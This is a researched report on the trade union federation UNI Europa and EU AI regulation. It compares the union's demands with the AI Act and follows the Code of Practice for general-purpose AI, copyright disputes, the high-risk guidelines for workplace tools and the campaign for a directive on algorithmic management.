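# UNI Europa on the EU AI Act: the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, workplace guidance and the Digital Omnibus

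## What UNI Europa asked of the AI Act and what workers got

UNI Europa is the European trade union federation for service workers. It represents about 7 million people in 50 countries through its member national unions. Its home page gives the number of member unions as 242, but another of its pages gives 272. From Brussels, the federation lobbies the EU institutions and helps unions that face the same multinational employer act together. It also holds European-level talks with employers' organisations. The EU calls the two sides of such talks the social partners. They have formal committees in ten of the federation's sectors, according to the *UNI Europa* entry in the industrial relations dictionary published by Eurofound, the EU labour agency.

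Those sectors, as UNI Europa lists them, include shops, banks, post and logistics, telecoms and IT, cleaning and security, agency work, care, gambling and the media. The federation is the European regional organisation of UNI Global Union, which has 20 million workers worldwide, according to Bruegel's profile *Oliver Roethig*. UNI MEI is UNI Global Union's media, entertainment and arts sector, and its European branch groups more than 70 unions and guilds of technicians, screenwriters, directors and others. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) is a wider body that speaks for national confederations and European sector federations. Together they have 45 million workers, according to ETUC's *The EU needs a Dedicated Directive on Algorithmic Management and AI* (2025). UNI Europa belongs to ETUC, and Roethig, who has led UNI Europa since 2011, sits on ETUC's executive committee, but the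 bodies publish separately and do not speak for one another.

AI reached service work early because so much of that work is done by phone, at a till or on a screen, and leaves a record that software can measure. Unions use the term algorithmic management for the use of software to monitor, assess, schedule, reward or dismiss workers. HR Policy Global (2024) reported that a conference in January 2024 heard survey findings from the Nordic countries that 76% of workers in sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing experience at least one form of it. The practice is also common in other sectors. *AI at Work* (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, 2025) cites an OECD survey in which over 70% of managers said their firms used at least one automated tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate employees. Not all of this software is AI. Alessio Bertolini of the Oxford Internet Institute told Euronews (2025) that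 algorithmic management has existed in some form since the 1990s, and older software that only follows fixed rules may fall outside the EU's AI law.

### How the AI Act works

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems and models based on their risk. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a deal in December 2023 and signed the text on 13 June 2024, according to European Sources Online.

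The AI Act's method comes from product safety law, under which a manufacturer must show that a toy or a machine meets set requirements before selling it. The Act bans some practices outright, and high-risk systems are the next tier down. Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, describes two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. AI in a product that already needs an outside safety check is high-risk, and so is AI used for certain purposes in eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, the fourth of which is employment and the management of workers. Lower-risk systems, such as chatbots, are subject to transparency duties towards the people who interact with them, and most other software is subject to hardly any duties.

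Duties depend on a company's role. The provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and assess whether it complies with the rules. The deployer, which at work is the employer, uses the system under its own authority.

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Parliament and Council added it during the negotiations (Ponce Del Castillo 2024, *The EU's AI Act*), so UNI Europa's comments on the 2021 draft contain no demands about such models. Providers of these models can now use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

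Under the European Commission's (2025) timetable, the Act's duties were to take effect in stages. The bans and a duty on AI literacy applied from 2 February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. The rules for Annex III systems, including those for hiring and managing workers, were to apply from 2 August 2026, and everything was to be in force a year later. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), an amending law of July 2026, has since changed some dates and duties. The comparison below uses the Act as adopted in 2024.

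### The demands of June 2021

UNI Europa had been working on AI for some two years when the draft AI Act appeared. In its response to the Commission's draft ethics guidelines, it accepted that the technology could benefit society and wanted collective agreements to deal with it at every level and in every sector. It also backed ETUC's response. In December 2019, a position paper from its IT and telecoms sector called for employee representatives to take part early when employers introduce AI (UNI Europa, 2019). Shortly before the draft Act, UNI Europa co-signed an open letter with some 60 civil society organisations. UNI Europa's *Civil society calls for AI red lines* describes the letter's aim as legal limits on practices such as biometric mass surveillance.

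UNI Europa's six-page *Comments on the Commission proposal for a regulation laying down harmonized rules* (2021) first criticise the draft for ignoring the role of social partners and collective bargaining when employers bring in new technology. They also criticise its definition of "users", the group to whom the draft gave rights and duties. The term meant whoever has an AI system under their authority, which in a workplace is the employer or a line manager. The draft provided no information, consultation or protection for the worker whom the system ranks or times. The final Act replaced the confusing term "user" with "deployer" but kept the same structure.

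The table compares the main demands with the final text. The draft already contained some protection, so each verdict depends on what Parliament and Council added to it.

| UNI Europa's demand, June 2021 | Final text, 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information, consultation and participation of workers' representatives as a condition of compliance | Article 26(7): employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system | Partly met |
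| High-risk status for every AI system that affects workers | Annex III, point 4: a list of uses, with exemptions under Article 6(3) | Refused |
| A ban on biometric identification and monitoring of workers | Article 5(1)(f): a ban on emotion recognition at work, except for medical or safety reasons | Partly met |
| Conformity assessment by an independent body | Article 43(2): the provider assesses its own system | Refused |
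| Impact assessment by public authorities, with unions involved | Article 27: some deployers, mostly public bodies, assess the impact themselves | Refused |
| A place for unions in the governance of the AI Board | Article 67: an advisory forum, with social partners named only in a recital | Partly met |
| No regulatory sandboxes for workplace AI | Article 57: sandboxes in every member state, with no exception for workplaces | Refused |
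| A right to contest decisions and obtain a remedy | Article 86: a right to an explanation | Partly met |
| Training for workers, including those who oversee AI | Articles 4 and 26(2): AI literacy for staff who use AI, and trained overseers | Partly met |
| Survival of stronger national laws and collective agreements | Article 2(11): the Act does not stand in their way | Met |

UNI Europa's one clear success is that the Act allows stronger worker protections in other laws and agreements. It had feared that a uniform EU rule would override a Spanish law on algorithmic transparency or the German system in which works councils share in certain decisions. Article 2(11) lets the EU and member states keep or introduce laws more favourable to workers and encourage collective agreements that go further, but it does not itself create any such laws or agreements. The *Article 2* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu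 shows this provision unchanged after the 2026 amendments.

Workers gained a real but narrow right to information. Article 26, in the European Commission's online edition, requires employers to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be subject to a high-risk system. Employers must do this before they put the system into use, which may be well after they have bought it. UNI Europa had asked for consultation as well as information, so that representatives could give a view that the employer has to consider. IndustriAll Europe, the separate federation for manufacturing unions, objected that consultation had been "relegated to a recital". Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which help courts to interpret it but impose no duties.

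The high-risk list gave UNI Europa less than it may seem. In its comments, UNI Europa had invoked the precautionary principle, arguing that an employer has power over workers from the start, so a regulator that waits for harm before adding a system to the list acts too late. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 57* shows that the final class covers recruitment, decisions on terms of work, promotion and dismissal, and the monitoring or evaluation of workers. It covers task allocation only when this is based on individual behaviour, traits or characteristics, although UNI Europa's own summary of the draft mentions task allocation without that condition. Software that sets shifts from a forecast of customer numbers could therefore fall outside the class, however much it disrupts people's hours. The legislators also exempted listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because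 they do not materially influence a decision. *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that a listed system that profiles individuals always stays high-risk, a limit on the exemption that has some value to workers.

The final Act bans more than the draft did. UNI Europa had singled out software meant to detect emotions, personality or lies from faces and voices, which it called highly unreliable among ethnically and culturally diverse people. Article 5(1)(f) now forbids emotion recognition at work except for medical and safety uses, a rule clearly relevant to call centres. Under the definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban covers only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, so it does not cover a tool that assesses an agent's mood from the words of a typed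 chat. UNI Europa had also asked for general bans on using face recognition to track staff and on cameras in the homes of people who work there, but the Act contains neither.

A biased hiring tool may look sound to the company that sells it, and UNI Europa wanted an independent public body to assess such systems. Article 43 instead prescribes "internal control" for employment systems, which means that the provider examines its own documentation and quality management without an outside assessor. The Commission may later extend outside assessment to these systems, after considering how well internal control has worked and the capacity of the assessing bodies. Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights themselves before they use a high-risk system, but it leaves out many private employers. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* indicates that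 the article is aimed at bodies governed by public law. It also covers private firms that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers when they score customers, but not an ordinary retailer that screens job applicants.

UNI Europa also opposed regulatory sandboxes for workplace systems. A sandbox is a controlled setting in which a provider develops and tests AI under an authority's supervision. Supporters see it as a way to find faults before a product reaches the market. UNI Europa thought that social faults matter at work as well as technical ones, and wanted research into both before anyone tried the systems on staff. The legislators kept the sandboxes and made no exception for workplace systems.

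The AI Board, which coordinates the Act's application, consists of member states' representatives. Unions can reach it only through the advisory forum, whose members under Article 67 come from industry, start-ups, small firms, civil society and academia. Article 67 does not mention unions, though Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 150* page shows that the recital counts the social partners as part of civil society. The forum was not set up until June 2026. *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by the civil society law organisation ECNL, found that 36 of the forum's 174 members represent registered non-profits. That figure does not separate unions from other groups, but it leaves little room for them.

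Article 86 entitles workers to an explanation when an employer uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must explain the part the system played and the main elements of the decision, but need not reconsider it. Anyone who believes that a company has broken the Act, including a union, can also complain to the national market surveillance authority, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* sets out, but that authority polices products and does not reinstate dismissed workers. It would be rash to credit the unions with these provisions, because a match between a demand and a clause does not show that the demand led to the clause, and BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) counts Article 86 as the result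 of the European consumer organisation's own campaign.

### Product safety and collective rights

UNI Europa's separate demands rest on a general argument, which ETUC put more bluntly. In a draft resolution of December 2022, ETUC (2022) called the AI Act unsuitable for regulating AI at work. Product law covers whether a system meets its requirements when the provider sells it, but much of the harm at work comes from systems that do meet them. For example, a program can time every call in a contact centre accurately and without bias, and the employer can then set a target that wears people out. No conformity assessment will catch that, because nothing is wrong with the product. One agent cannot easily refuse the target either, because the employer has the right to direct, monitor and discipline workers. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Law* places this imbalance at the root of labour law.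 The remedy therefore has to be collective. In its comments, UNI Europa says unions should negotiate the expected rate of output and receive raw assessment data broken down by gender, age and ethnicity, so that they can check for bias, which a worker who sees only her own score cannot do.

Defenders of the Act can answer that other EU law already covers consultation. Directive 2002/14/EC obliges employers above a certain size to inform and consult representatives on decisions likely to bring substantial changes in work organisation. Recital 92 leaves those obligations untouched, and Article 2(11) protects any stronger ones. The Act also rests largely on Article 114 of the EU treaty, which gives the EU power to harmonise the internal market but excludes measures on "the rights and interests of employed persons", so a full consultation right might not have survived in court. Recital 92 describes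 the information duty as "ancillary and necessary" to protecting fundamental rights, wording that was probably chosen with that limit in mind.

This answer is more convincing about where collective rights belong than about whether workers have them. Member states may limit the 2002 directive to undertakings with at least 50 employees or establishments with at least 20, which leaves out many shops and restaurants. Recital 92 itself provides for workplaces where the conditions of existing consultation law "are not fulfilled". In January 2024 Nicolas Schmit, then the EU commissioner for jobs, suggested expanding the directive to include algorithmic management, according to HR Policy Global. That proposal would make little sense if the existing law were already sufficient.

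Collective bargaining partly fills the gap left by the AI Act. UNI Europa's *New studies show 42 per cent of trade unions are already negotiating* (2024) reports a survey of 148 representatives of its affiliates in 32 countries. In the survey, 42 per cent of unions were bargaining on AI, and a fifth already had an agreement that dealt with it. The survey did not cover workplaces without a union. Ireland's Financial Services Union has an agreement dealing with AI in banking, according to UNI Global Union's *6th UNI Europa Conference opens in Belfast* (2025).

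The ban on emotion recognition and the duty to inform show that a product law can protect workers, but the 2024 text appears to leave the balance of power at work roughly unchanged. A German works council can use an Article 26(7) notice to open talks it already has a right to, while staff in a small firm with no representatives only learn from the notice what is about to happen to them. The EU went further for platform workers, such as delivery riders, in the same month that Parliament approved the Act. Its new rules for them require human oversight of automated decisions that affect working conditions and give workers access to the information behind those decisions, BusinessWorld reported. Roethig welcomed both laws that week as "a step in the right direction" and asked the next Commission for "an AI Act for the workplace".

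## Who was heard in drafting the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are short. Article 53 requires providers to document their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 also requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. Parliament and Council left the detail to a code of practice, so the people who wrote it had some influence over what companies such as OpenAI and Google do to comply. UNI Europa had asked in 2021 for union seats in the Act's governance, but even the advisory forum did not exist yet when the Code was being drafted, so unions that wanted a say had to apply like anyone else.

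### How the drafting worked

Article 56 makes the AI Office, the Commission unit that oversees general-purpose AI, responsible for getting codes of practice written. The Office may invite model providers and national authorities to take part. Civil society organisations, industry and academia may "support the process", but the article does not mention unions.

The Office called for participants on 30 July 2024, and a public consultation that closed in September drew 427 submissions. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake, wrote the text as chairs and vice-chairs. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the Office chose them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety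 & Security Chapter* page, the nine who wrote the safety chapter said they had experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening plenary online on 30 September 2024 and then worked in four groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means and how to govern it inside a company. In each round, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, the chairs published a draft, the groups met online to discuss it, and participants could comment at the meeting or in writing within two weeks. The chairs then revised the text. Speaking time was divided into slots, and COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain, received one, according to its report *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

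Model providers also met the chairs in separate workshops in every round, because the Commission regarded providers as "the main addressees of the Code". The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. The European Commission (2024) named that workshop and the public consultation as the basis of the draft. The four working groups first met to discuss the text the week after it appeared.

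The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. They missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025, and the final Code came out on 10 July. In a closing message published by CEPIC, the association of picture agencies, the AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and over 1,600 written responses.

### Unions took part as rightsholders

UNI Europa appears to have made no public statement on the Code. UNI MEI, but not UNI Europa, signed the three joint statements that creators' organisations issued about it in February, March and July 2025.

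The second of these, European Visual Artists' *Joint statement by a coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders* (2025), dated 28 March, is the best evidence that union bodies took part. Its 39 signatories declared that they had "participated constructively in the drafting process" and had commented on earlier drafts. They included UNI MEI, the international federations of actors and of musicians, and the European Federation of Journalists. Because the declaration was collective, it does not establish what each organisation did, but at least one of the union federations probably contributed.

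They were there because their members hold copyright and related rights. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) lists model providers, small firms, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil society organisations as having given input. It does not list unions or social partners. ETUC reported the third draft to unions in its *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), though it is unclear whether it sent in comments of its own.

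Two days after the opening plenary, UNI Europa held a conference on AI and creative work with the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, a German political foundation. According to UNI Global Union's *How creative and cultural workers shape Generative AI* (2024), Roethig said there that what mattered was how creative workers, producers and investors share the productivity gains from AI. His model was the Writers Guild of America, which won limits on AI in scriptwriting after a 148-day strike. Johannes Studinger, the head of UNI MEI, thought it unacceptable for AI to displace authors' work.

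Delegates raised the same concerns at UNI Europa's conference in Belfast in March 2025, the month of the third draft. Philippa Childs of the British union BECTU said that 66% of its members expected AI to have a negative impact and that a lack of transparency was already harming creators, especially freelancers. Riccardo Saccone of Italy's SLC-CGIL wanted binding European legislation because he thought generative AI was undermining copyright. UNI Global Union's *6th UNI Europa Conference closes with powerful call to defend democracy* attributes these views to the individual delegates and does not mention the Code. A voluntary code for AI models could hardly have settled how a producer and a screenwriter divide the savings from AI, which may explain why UNI Europa put its effort elsewhere.

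### The letter of February 2025

On 17 February 2025, UNI MEI and 14 other organisations of authors, performers and journalists wrote about the second draft of the Code to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, and Glenn Micallef, the commissioner for culture. Their letter, published in AEPO-ARTIS's *'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'-Joint letter from authors and performers* (2025), accuses the drafters of favouring AI companies. Most of its objections depend on a rule in EU copyright law.

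Text and data mining means running software over large amounts of material to find patterns. This usually involves copying the material, which would normally need the rightsholder's permission. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive removes that requirement if the miner has lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not expressly opted out. Most lawyers take this exception to cover training AI models, according to Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025). The 15 organisations replied that several member states and academics doubt this, because the EU was not thinking of generative AI when it adopted the exception.

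An online opt-out works only if the software that collects the data can read it. Robots.txt is a text file in which a website's operator lists the pages that automated crawlers may or may not fetch. A newspaper can use it to keep an AI company's crawler out. An actor or a songwriter usually cannot, because other people run the sites that carry their work, and the file applies to a website rather than to every copy of a work. Even COMMUNIA, which thought parts of the copyright section were too strict, agreed that the method works poorly for music and film.

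The table tracks objections to the Code's own text. Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025) wrote the third draft's copyright section, in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the Future of Life Institute reproduces the section's final version.

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful access | "Reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure it | No bypassing of paywalls and similar barriers | No bypassing of paywalls and similar barriers |
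| Piracy sites | "Reasonable and proportionate measures" to avoid widely known ones | "Reasonable efforts" to avoid those that courts or authorities recognise | A firm commitment to avoid those that courts or authorities recognise |
| Datasets from third parties | Checks on copyright status and lawful access | "Reasonable efforts" to learn whether the crawlers obeyed robots.txt | No commitment |
| Ways to opt out | Robots.txt, and "best efforts" for other signals | Robots.txt, and "best efforts" for agreed or standard signals | Robots.txt and agreed or standard signals |
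| Small firms | Exempt from 7 of 16 copyright indicators and from handling complaints | No specific exemptions | No specific exemptions, but duties in proportion to size |

The organisations' first complaint was that legal duties had shrunk to "reasonable" efforts. They had a point, because the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have committed providers to ensuring lawful access outright. COMMUNIA reported that rightsholders, providers and civil society groups at the working group meeting all doubted whether the softer wording fitted the copyright directive, some because it asked too little of providers and others because it might ask too much. The chairs replaced it with a ban on getting round technical barriers. Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, written by copyright lawyers, suggested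 this might be an improvement, but the March coalition objected that pirated copies often sit behind no barrier, or at least that lawful access means more than respecting paywalls.

By July the chairs had removed the phrase "reasonable efforts" from the copyright chapter. They had made the commitment on piracy sites firm and deleted the one on datasets scraped by others. On those datasets, the final text states only that copyright law still applies, so a provider can meet every commitment in the chapter without asking where a purchased dataset came from.

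The chair of the copyright group argued that the Code could not include a full commitment to any method other than robots.txt, because no other was in use on a large scale. The final Code gives the creators part of what they wanted. Providers must also obey other machine-readable signals, but only those that a standards body has adopted or that are technically mature, widely used by rightsholders and "generally agreed" in talks at EU level. AI companies take part in those talks, which gives them a chance to delay any signal they dislike. The creators gained more on information. Providers must publish which crawlers they use and notify rightsholders automatically of changes, whereas the third draft required only "reasonable measures" to make such information available.

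The exemptions for small firms were less serious than the letter implied. They covered record-keeping and complaints and could not release anyone from copyright law, although the organisations feared that small firms might think otherwise. The chairs ended most of the exemptions by scrapping all performance indicators, which also relieved large companies of paperwork that would have shown whether they kept their commitments. Every provider that signs the copyright chapter must now accept complaints about breaches of the Code, and only those, and act on them within a reasonable time. The second draft had let rightsholders complain about the use of a particular work.

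Providers have a separate duty to summarise their training data, and the Commission's template for the summary is mandatory, unlike the Code. The AI Office showed participants an outline in January 2025. The letter's signatories feared that the summary would not let them tell whether a company had lawful access to the material it used. The template adopted in July asks for the main sources of the data, including the largest web domains that the provider scraped, but not for a list of works. A screenwriter may therefore learn that a company scraped a certain site but not whether it took her script. Companies defend such limits by citing trade secrets, which the March coalition called a misuse of the law.

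Finally, the organisations complained that the AI Office was not open about "who is actually participating". The Commission's page on the drafting did link to a document about the professional organisations in the plenary, so participation was probably not entirely secret. But a list of names would not show what each participant had asked for. The second draft, for example, explains changes to its list of systemic risks without attributing them to any participant.

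### From creators to the whole copyright industry

The March statement was harsher than the February letter. Its signatories wrote that "no Code would be better" than the third draft. Film producers, record companies, newspaper publishers and other businesses that employ or commission UNI MEI's members had joined, and the demands changed accordingly. The February signatories had called fair pay essential for authors and performers who allow the use of their work. The March signatories asked AI companies to seek permission first but did not mention what creators should then be paid. For a union, this is a drawback of joining a wide coalition, since a licence fee paid to a studio does not necessarily reach the people who made the film.

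Forty organisations, again including UNI MEI but not UNI Europa, rejected the outcome on 30 July 2025. The *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025) condemns the Code, the Commission's guidelines and the template as a "missed opportunity" and asks the Commission to reopen them. It does not go through the copyright chapter measure by measure or mention the firmer commitments on piracy sites and opt-outs. Creators' organisations seem to have been heard on several points of wording but lost on the datasets and the template, which matter more to anyone trying to find out whether a company has used their work. It is hard to say how much the union federations contributed to the gains, because publishers, MEPs and others were pressing for similar changes.

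### Systemic risk and the missing subject of jobs

The February letter also called AI's impact on authors and performers "a systemic risk". If the chairs had agreed, the makers of the most capable models would have had to assess and reduce that impact. Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale.

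The claim is strong on scale, as the July coalition put employment in the cultural and creative sectors and copyright-intensive industries at nearly 17 million. Harm to fundamental rights is also arguable, because the EU's Charter protects intellectual property. The claim is weakest on the link to advanced capabilities. Unlicensed training is not specific to the most capable models, since a small, old model can also be trained on a novel without permission. Replacement of translators or voice actors fits the definition better because it depends on how good the models are, but the letter does not separate this harm from unlicensed training.

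The final Code does not adopt the claim. According to ALLAI (2025), it requires particular attention to four categories of risk, namely weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other risks to the five interests in the Act's definition. A company could in principle examine the effect on creators as part of this, but the Code leaves that to the company's judgement.

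Neither jobs nor working conditions appear in the first and second drafts' lists of systemic risks. The nearest entry is "economic stability", which was listed among many other possible risks for providers to consider. One of the second draft's criteria for choosing risks was that a model provider can assess them. Job losses would not easily meet this criterion, because they depend largely on how employers use a model. Both drafts treated large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk, and the second gave the example of high-stakes automated decisions, which could include screening job applicants. Discrimination is not among the four categories in the final Code. Its omission was probably a greater loss for service workers than anything in the copyright chapter, and none of the three creators' statements mentions it.

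### The case for a narrow Code

The chairs could answer that they had no mandate to do more. They said the Act guided them on what the Code may cover, and the Act's chapter on general-purpose models contains no duties towards workers. Adding such duties would have taken the Code beyond the law it was meant to explain. COMMUNIA argued similarly that a code under the AI Act should not try to define "lawful access" in copyright law, because only the EU's Court of Justice can do so. The final copyright chapter accordingly leaves copyright law unchanged and states that following the Code does not amount to complying with that law, so creators keep the same rights to sue.

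Industry wanted the Code to be narrower still. In February 2025, the European Tech Alliance, which represents European technology companies, asked for lower compliance costs, according to Agence Europe's *Future General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, urged the chairs not to go beyond the Act's text. The Code is also voluntary, so providers may refuse to sign it. The MEP Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said that providers "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. He also considered the provisions on copyright and fundamental rights a success.

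The legal argument is strong on working conditions. But it does not explain why the drafters dropped the checks on third-party datasets, which plainly concern copyright compliance, or why they took discrimination off the list even though the Act's definition names fundamental rights. The chairs also did not keep to a minimum everywhere. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

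### Who has signed, and how the Code applies in 2026

The Commission and the AI Board have accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. In September 2026 the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act, but they have to show compliance in some other way, which the Commission expects to involve more paperwork and less legal certainty.

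The AI Office could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models in the rules' first year. According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), its powers over new models began in August 2026, and its powers over models already on the market begin in August 2027. The companies that signed the Code have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply it consistently. Creators and unions do not sign the Code, so they appear to have no place on the Taskforce. Their main recourse is the complaints procedure, which is open to rightsholders and their authorised representatives. A media union could presumably act as a representative.

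That route is not available with every large provider. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter and must meet its transparency and copyright duties by other means. A voice actor who suspects that xAI trained on her recordings can rely on the Act and on copyright law, but xAI has not promised to provide a contact point or answer her complaint.

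## Guidance, standards and the demand for a separate law on AI at work

The Code of Practice is for companies that make general-purpose AI models. Shop assistants and call-centre agents are more likely to notice the software their employers buy to manage staff. If that software counts as high-risk under the AI Act, the provider must control its risks and the employer must tell staff before using it. Otherwise, hardly any of these duties apply. The Act's list of high-risk uses at work is short and general, so its scope depends a good deal on how the Commission and national regulators interpret it.

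### Which tools count as high-risk

On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) and invited comments until 23 June. The guidelines are intended for providers, deployers and market surveillance authorities. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, as the European Commission (2026) acknowledges in the draft's general principles. Regulators will probably follow them all the same. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* (2026), a law firm briefing, calls them the most authoritative indication so far of how officials will approach classification. The final version may draw some lines differently.

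According to another law firm's analysis, Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026), the draft classes a recruitment system as high-risk if its output meaningfully shapes who gets access to a job, even when a person makes the final choice. An employer therefore cannot avoid the rules by having a manager approve each recommendation. The draft covers systems used on freelancers and self-employed people as well as employees.

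The two law firms list many of the draft's examples, including some of similar tools that the draft classifies differently.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Job applications | Scores or ranks candidates | Sorts CVs into a searchable database without scoring them |
| Working time | Allocates shifts by punctuality, acceptance rates or customer ratings | Compiles attendance records |
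| Deliveries | Rates workers on deliveries completed per hour | Shows label and route errors to the worker only |
| Careers | Gives out the best assignments by a behaviour score | Tidies the wording of promotion reports after the decision |

The shift scheduler matters most to UNI Europa's members in shops. The draft treats it as high-risk because it affects pay and progression, which makes it hard for a vendor to argue that rota software is only a logistics tool. But that reasoning depends on the scheduler using behavioural data, so one that uses only customer forecasts is probably not high-risk.

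The delivery tracker raises a different problem. It stays outside the high-risk category only if nobody uses it to evaluate individuals, yet it may collect much the same data as a tool that rates couriers by the hour. Workers cannot easily check who else sees the output. The Act does not require employers to notify anyone about a tool that is not high-risk, so workers' representatives may never have reason to ask. Faegre Drinker adds that the draft also excludes monitoring that supports workers' performance without pushing them to produce more. A vendor could describe software that prompts call-centre agents during calls as support, though the agents might well see it as pressure.

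Some tools on the right of the table fall within the Act's list but are exempt under Article 6(3). A listed system can be exempt if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work. The CV database qualifies because it does a narrow task and leaves the choice of candidates to the recruiter. The provider decides for itself whether its system meets one of these conditions.

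Systems that profile people cannot use this route. Profiling means any automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability or performance at work. McCann FitzGerald expects the rule to keep a substantial share of personnel software in the high-risk class. This is good news for unions, but it falls well short of UNI Europa's 2021 demand that every AI system affecting workers count as high-risk. Guidelines could not have met that demand, because they can only interpret the Act's list.

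### From legal duties to technical checks

Article 9 of the Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to have a risk management system, but does not say which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. Technical standards are supposed to supply that detail, and the Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. A provider that follows a standard is presumed to meet the duties it covers, once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Providers of employment systems assess their own products, so in practice they check them against the standard.

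ETUC's task force, which tries to influence these texts, met on 13 June 2025 to review two drafts, one on risk management and the other on quality management, meaning the procedures a company follows to keep its systems compliant. It then sent joint comments to the working group. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* reports that ETUC wanted the standards to reflect workers' needs and contain strong safeguards, but does not set out ETUC's objections. Both drafts drew many comments, and the standards bodies expected to adopt the final texts in 2026.

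The risk management standard is probably the more important of the two for workers. A provider could take "risk" to mean only wrong or biased results, or could also consider whether an accurate system sets a pace of work that makes people ill. The Act aims to protect health, which allows the broader reading. But even a standard that adopted it would govern only the product, not the targets an employer sets with it.

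### The campaign for a directive

ETUC therefore wrote to members of the European Parliament on 13 October 2025, through its deputy general secretary, Isabelle Schömann, to ask for a separate directive on algorithmic management and AI at work. A directive sets goals that each member state must write into its own law. ETUC's national confederations and European federations unanimously supported the request. UNI Europa is one of those federations, so it is committed to the request in general terms, though it did not write the letter.

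The letter calls for human oversight of all AI-driven decisions, paid training, and collective bargaining over data collection and surveillance. It also raises liability for harm caused by AI, which the debate on personnel software usually leaves out. ETUC condemned the Commission's decision to withdraw a planned directive on this liability, and warned that workers who operate AI systems could end up being blamed for the systems' mistakes.

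Only the Commission can propose most EU laws, but Parliament can formally ask it to propose one. MEPs voted to do so on 17 December 2025, by 451 votes to 45 with 153 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). In the resolution, Parliament asks for "a proposal" and does not name a directive, although Article 153(2)(b), one of the treaty articles it cites as a legal basis, provides for directives.

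The recommendations attached to the resolution go further than the AI Act in several ways. They cover automated systems that monitor workers or that make or support decisions about them, whether or not the software is AI, so they would apply to the forecast-based scheduler. Employers would have to explain in writing what a system does, what data it uses and how it affects working conditions. Only a human could decide to hire, dismiss or discipline someone or change their pay. Workers could ask for an explanation and a review of other important decisions, and labour inspectors would check the systems.

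Parliament also wants to ban employers from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological states, private communications or time off duty, and from predicting whether they will join a union. Unlike the Act's ban on emotion recognition, this wording is not limited to biometric data, so it would seem to cover tools that infer mood from typed messages.

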